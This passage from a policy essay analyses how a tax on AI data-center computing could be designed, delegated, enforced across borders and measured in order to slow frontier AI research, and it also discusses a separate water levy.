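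The minimum would apply to operators with more than $25 billion in data-center assets, and to any data center that does more than half its work for one of the customers spending $2 billion a year. A developer could not avoid the rule by having a friendly landlord own the building and undercharge for it, or by guaranteeing the landlord's loans in exchange for control. These rules were meant to protect revenue, but a levy on research needs them even more, because research produces no sales.

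The staff leave foreign data centers for later, and want to consider whether America's lead in data centers would keep companies at home. Relying on that lead may be sensible at a tax rate of 2%, but it would be reckless at 200%. They also ask only about foreign sites that serve the American market. A training run in Brazil serves no customers until the model is finished, so a tax based on where the customers are would miss it. The law would have to tax an American company's research wherever its chips are.

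The white paper would tax data centers in orbit more strictly than those in Canada. Any services that orbital data centers provide to American customers would be taxable. If the owner claimed that its satellite was foreign property, American customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments. Withholding could also work for foreign data centers on the ground. Under a 10% levy, an American developer that rented $1 billion of computing in the Gulf would withhold $100 million and send it to the Treasury. If the developer owned the site through a foreign subsidiary, it might pay no rent, but the government could tax the calculated minimum instead.

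### Who would set the rate

A fixed levy loses its effect as chips use less power and developers grow richer, so someone must be able to raise it quickly. In Virginia, only the legislature can raise the rate, because it is written into the budget. The utility regulator can issue guidelines but can't change the rate. Virginia writes a budget every two years, and computing that triples every year grows ninefold in that time.

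The law could instead contain a formula for adjusting the tax rate. Suppose it sets a target for research computing and developers exceed it by 20%. If the elasticity is 1, the price including tax has to rise by 20%, so a 50% tax becomes an 80% tax. If the elasticity is only 0.5, the tax has to rise to 116%. The government would not need to know the elasticity in advance, because it could correct the rate again after the next measurement. It could also tie the rate to tests of capability, which measure something closer to the danger but are easier for a developer to influence, for instance by keeping its best model unreleased and untested.

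felipecalerof suggests deciding the path of restrictions ahead of time, so that they tighten or loosen by default unless officials intervene. Automatic triggers could respond to rapid growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or to a jump in how much AI speeds up researchers' work. He sees a case for starting with a weak version, which would be easier to pass and could become stricter later. But he also recognizes that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when some other tool would be better.

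American courts would probably allow Congress to leave the rate to an agency, within limits. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Congress authorize the president to adjust tariffs by a formula, and in 1989 it declined to apply a stricter rule to taxes than to other delegated powers. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a charge on telephone companies that the communications regulator revises every quarter. That charge pays for the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet access, and Ramzanali lists an expansion of the fund among his ways to tax AI. The law sets no numerical cap on the charge, but it specifies what the money is for and that the amount should be sufficient. A law that gave an agency a target for research computing, a formula and a maximum rate would probably survive a legal challenge, but one that directed the agency to slow AI as much as it saw fit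 would likely be challenged in court.

States have less room to act, because they can't tax a training run in the state next door. They can tax electricity within their borders, and the AI Now Institute's *Levy Mandatory Taxes on Electricity Use* urges local governments to do so, with higher rates during emergencies such as heat waves. Ramzanali notes that some localities would need their state's permission. The Tax Foundation expects the investment to come regardless, and thinks state taxes help decide where. The White House wanted a national tax on cryptocurrency miners for the same reason, to avoid pushing them from one community to another. E&E News suggested that Virginia's deal could become an example for other states, but that deal produced a levy of 1.1 cents, and slowing the frontier might take one two hundred times higher.

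Local governments can still stop individual projects. Despite Virginia's generous tax exemption, a company owned by Blackstone dropped its part of a planned 2,100-acre campus there after organized opposition and a mistake in the rezoning, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

Congress could make state levies more effective by letting companies subtract them from a federal one. A state without a levy would then gain no advantage. Congress did something similar with estate taxes in the 1920s, after Florida banned its own to attract wealthy residents. Moreno's bill would instead have the federal government take a dollar for every dollar of state subsidy, so states would have no reason to keep outbidding each other.

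### When the government needs the money

If Congress passes a data-center tax, the most likely reason is that it needs revenue. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the next highway bill needs more than $100 billion in new money and that Congress will have to raise the debt limit in the second half of 2027. Akin, another law firm, thinks narrow measures with Republican support have the best chance, such as ending immediate deductions for AI data centers, which would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. Both firms have a reason to alarm potential clients. By the earlier estimate, losing the immediate deduction would add about 2.9% to the price of chips for a profitable company, enough to delay frontier development by about a week.

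The elasticity determines whether reliance on the revenue would stop Congress from tightening a levy later. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on taxable computing.

| Tax on computing | Revenue if *e* = 1 | Revenue if *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| 100% | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 200% | $67 billion | $22 billion |
| 400% | $80 billion | $16 billion |

With an elasticity of 1, a higher rate always raises more money, so a government short of cash would be willing to increase it. With an elasticity of 2, revenue peaks at a 100% tax, and further increases slow research but reduce revenue. The conflict between slowing research and raising money is therefore greatest when research responds most to the tax. This conflict would also discourage a government from replacing the levy with a cap or a pause, since a developer that does no research pays no tax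 on it.

Wyden would spend his revenue on aid for workers whom AI displaces. This suits the levy better than highway spending would, because a slowdown that reduced the revenue might also reduce the number of people who need help. Virginia, by contrast, committed up to $1.2 billion over two years to core state services, according to Great Falls Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. A government that wanted to stay free to tighten the levy could put the money in a reserve, or pay it out in amounts that openly vary from year to year. It should not refund the money to developers in proportion to their computing, as Virginia does above its cap, because that cancels the incentive.

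### Where a water levy is useful

Data centers' water use warrants a separate policy, for reasons that have little to do with slowing frontier AI. Legislators in nearly 40 states considered about 100 measures on data centers' water use and related planning in 2025 and 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Draft bills take aim at water, electricity and impact funds* (2026). One Wyoming bill would limit very large data centers to a yearly average of 0.2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The legislature's water committee declined to sponsor it, but its author can still introduce it himself in January 2027.

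The example site would have to cut its water use by more than half to comply. The limit rises with electricity use, so a site that switches to dry cooling, which takes more electricity, gets a larger water allowance. A levy per gallon doesn't have this problem. It can also vary by river basin or aquifer, with a high rate where water is scarce and none where it is plentiful. Companies would then have a reason to build in wetter places, or to choose dry cooling in the desert. At the example site, $50 per thousand gallons was about enough to make dry cooling cheaper.

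A higher rate would have no further effect once the operator had switched, and with an elasticity of 1 the cost of switching would delay new capabilities by only two days. A levy on the volume of water used also can't prevent pollution. Wyoming senator Ogden Driskill thinks contamination of an aquifer may be a greater danger than data centers' water use. Only testing and rules on discharge can address contamination.

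### Finding out within a year

A levy the size of Virginia's would have too small an effect to measure. If research computing would otherwise have tripled in a year, the levy would cut that growth to a factor of 2.97, and no available measurement is accurate enough to detect the difference. The effect of a levy meant to cause a six-month delay should be much easier to detect, because once developers had fully adjusted, computing would grow by a factor of 1.73 in the first year instead of 3.

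The government would need a forecast made before the levy and a quarterly breakdown of each large developer's computing. felipecalerof wants companies to disclose this breakdown anyway, along with test results and how much AI speeds up their research. The figures should be in operations, because electricity use can fall while computing rises.

| What to measure | If the levy slows research | If it only raises prices |
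|---|---|---|
| Operations used for research | Well below the forecast | Close to the forecast |
| Research's share of all computing | Falls or holds steady | Rises |
| Number and size of experiments | Fall | Grow as before |
| Customers' prices and free access | Change little | Prices rise and free access shrinks |

Release dates would be little help in judging a levy's effect in its first year, because each developer releases only a few major models a year and a delay of several weeks could easily be chance. Data center construction would also respond too slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but companies planned next year's largest site long ago. Chip purchases should react sooner, and Epoch AI already estimates sales by quarter. Officials would also have to count the chips that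 American developers use abroad, or they might mistake a move overseas for a slowdown.

The timing of a levy could also make its effect on research hard to judge. If the levy rises in steps, as the tax on miners would have, developers may rush experiments before each increase and run fewer just after it. Research computing could also fall because investors had lost interest in AI. Comparing taxed developers with untaxed ones would help to separate the levy's effect from that of lost investment, although untaxed developers might be buying the chips that taxed ones gave up, which would distort the comparison.

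If research continues at the forecast pace despite the levy, the price developers pay for a chip-hour would help explain why. If that price has risen by the full levy, developers are less sensitive to price than the government assumed, and the rate has to go up. If the price has hardly moved, the cloud companies or chipmakers are absorbing the levy. A higher rate might then have no effect until their profits were gone, and a cap would work sooner.
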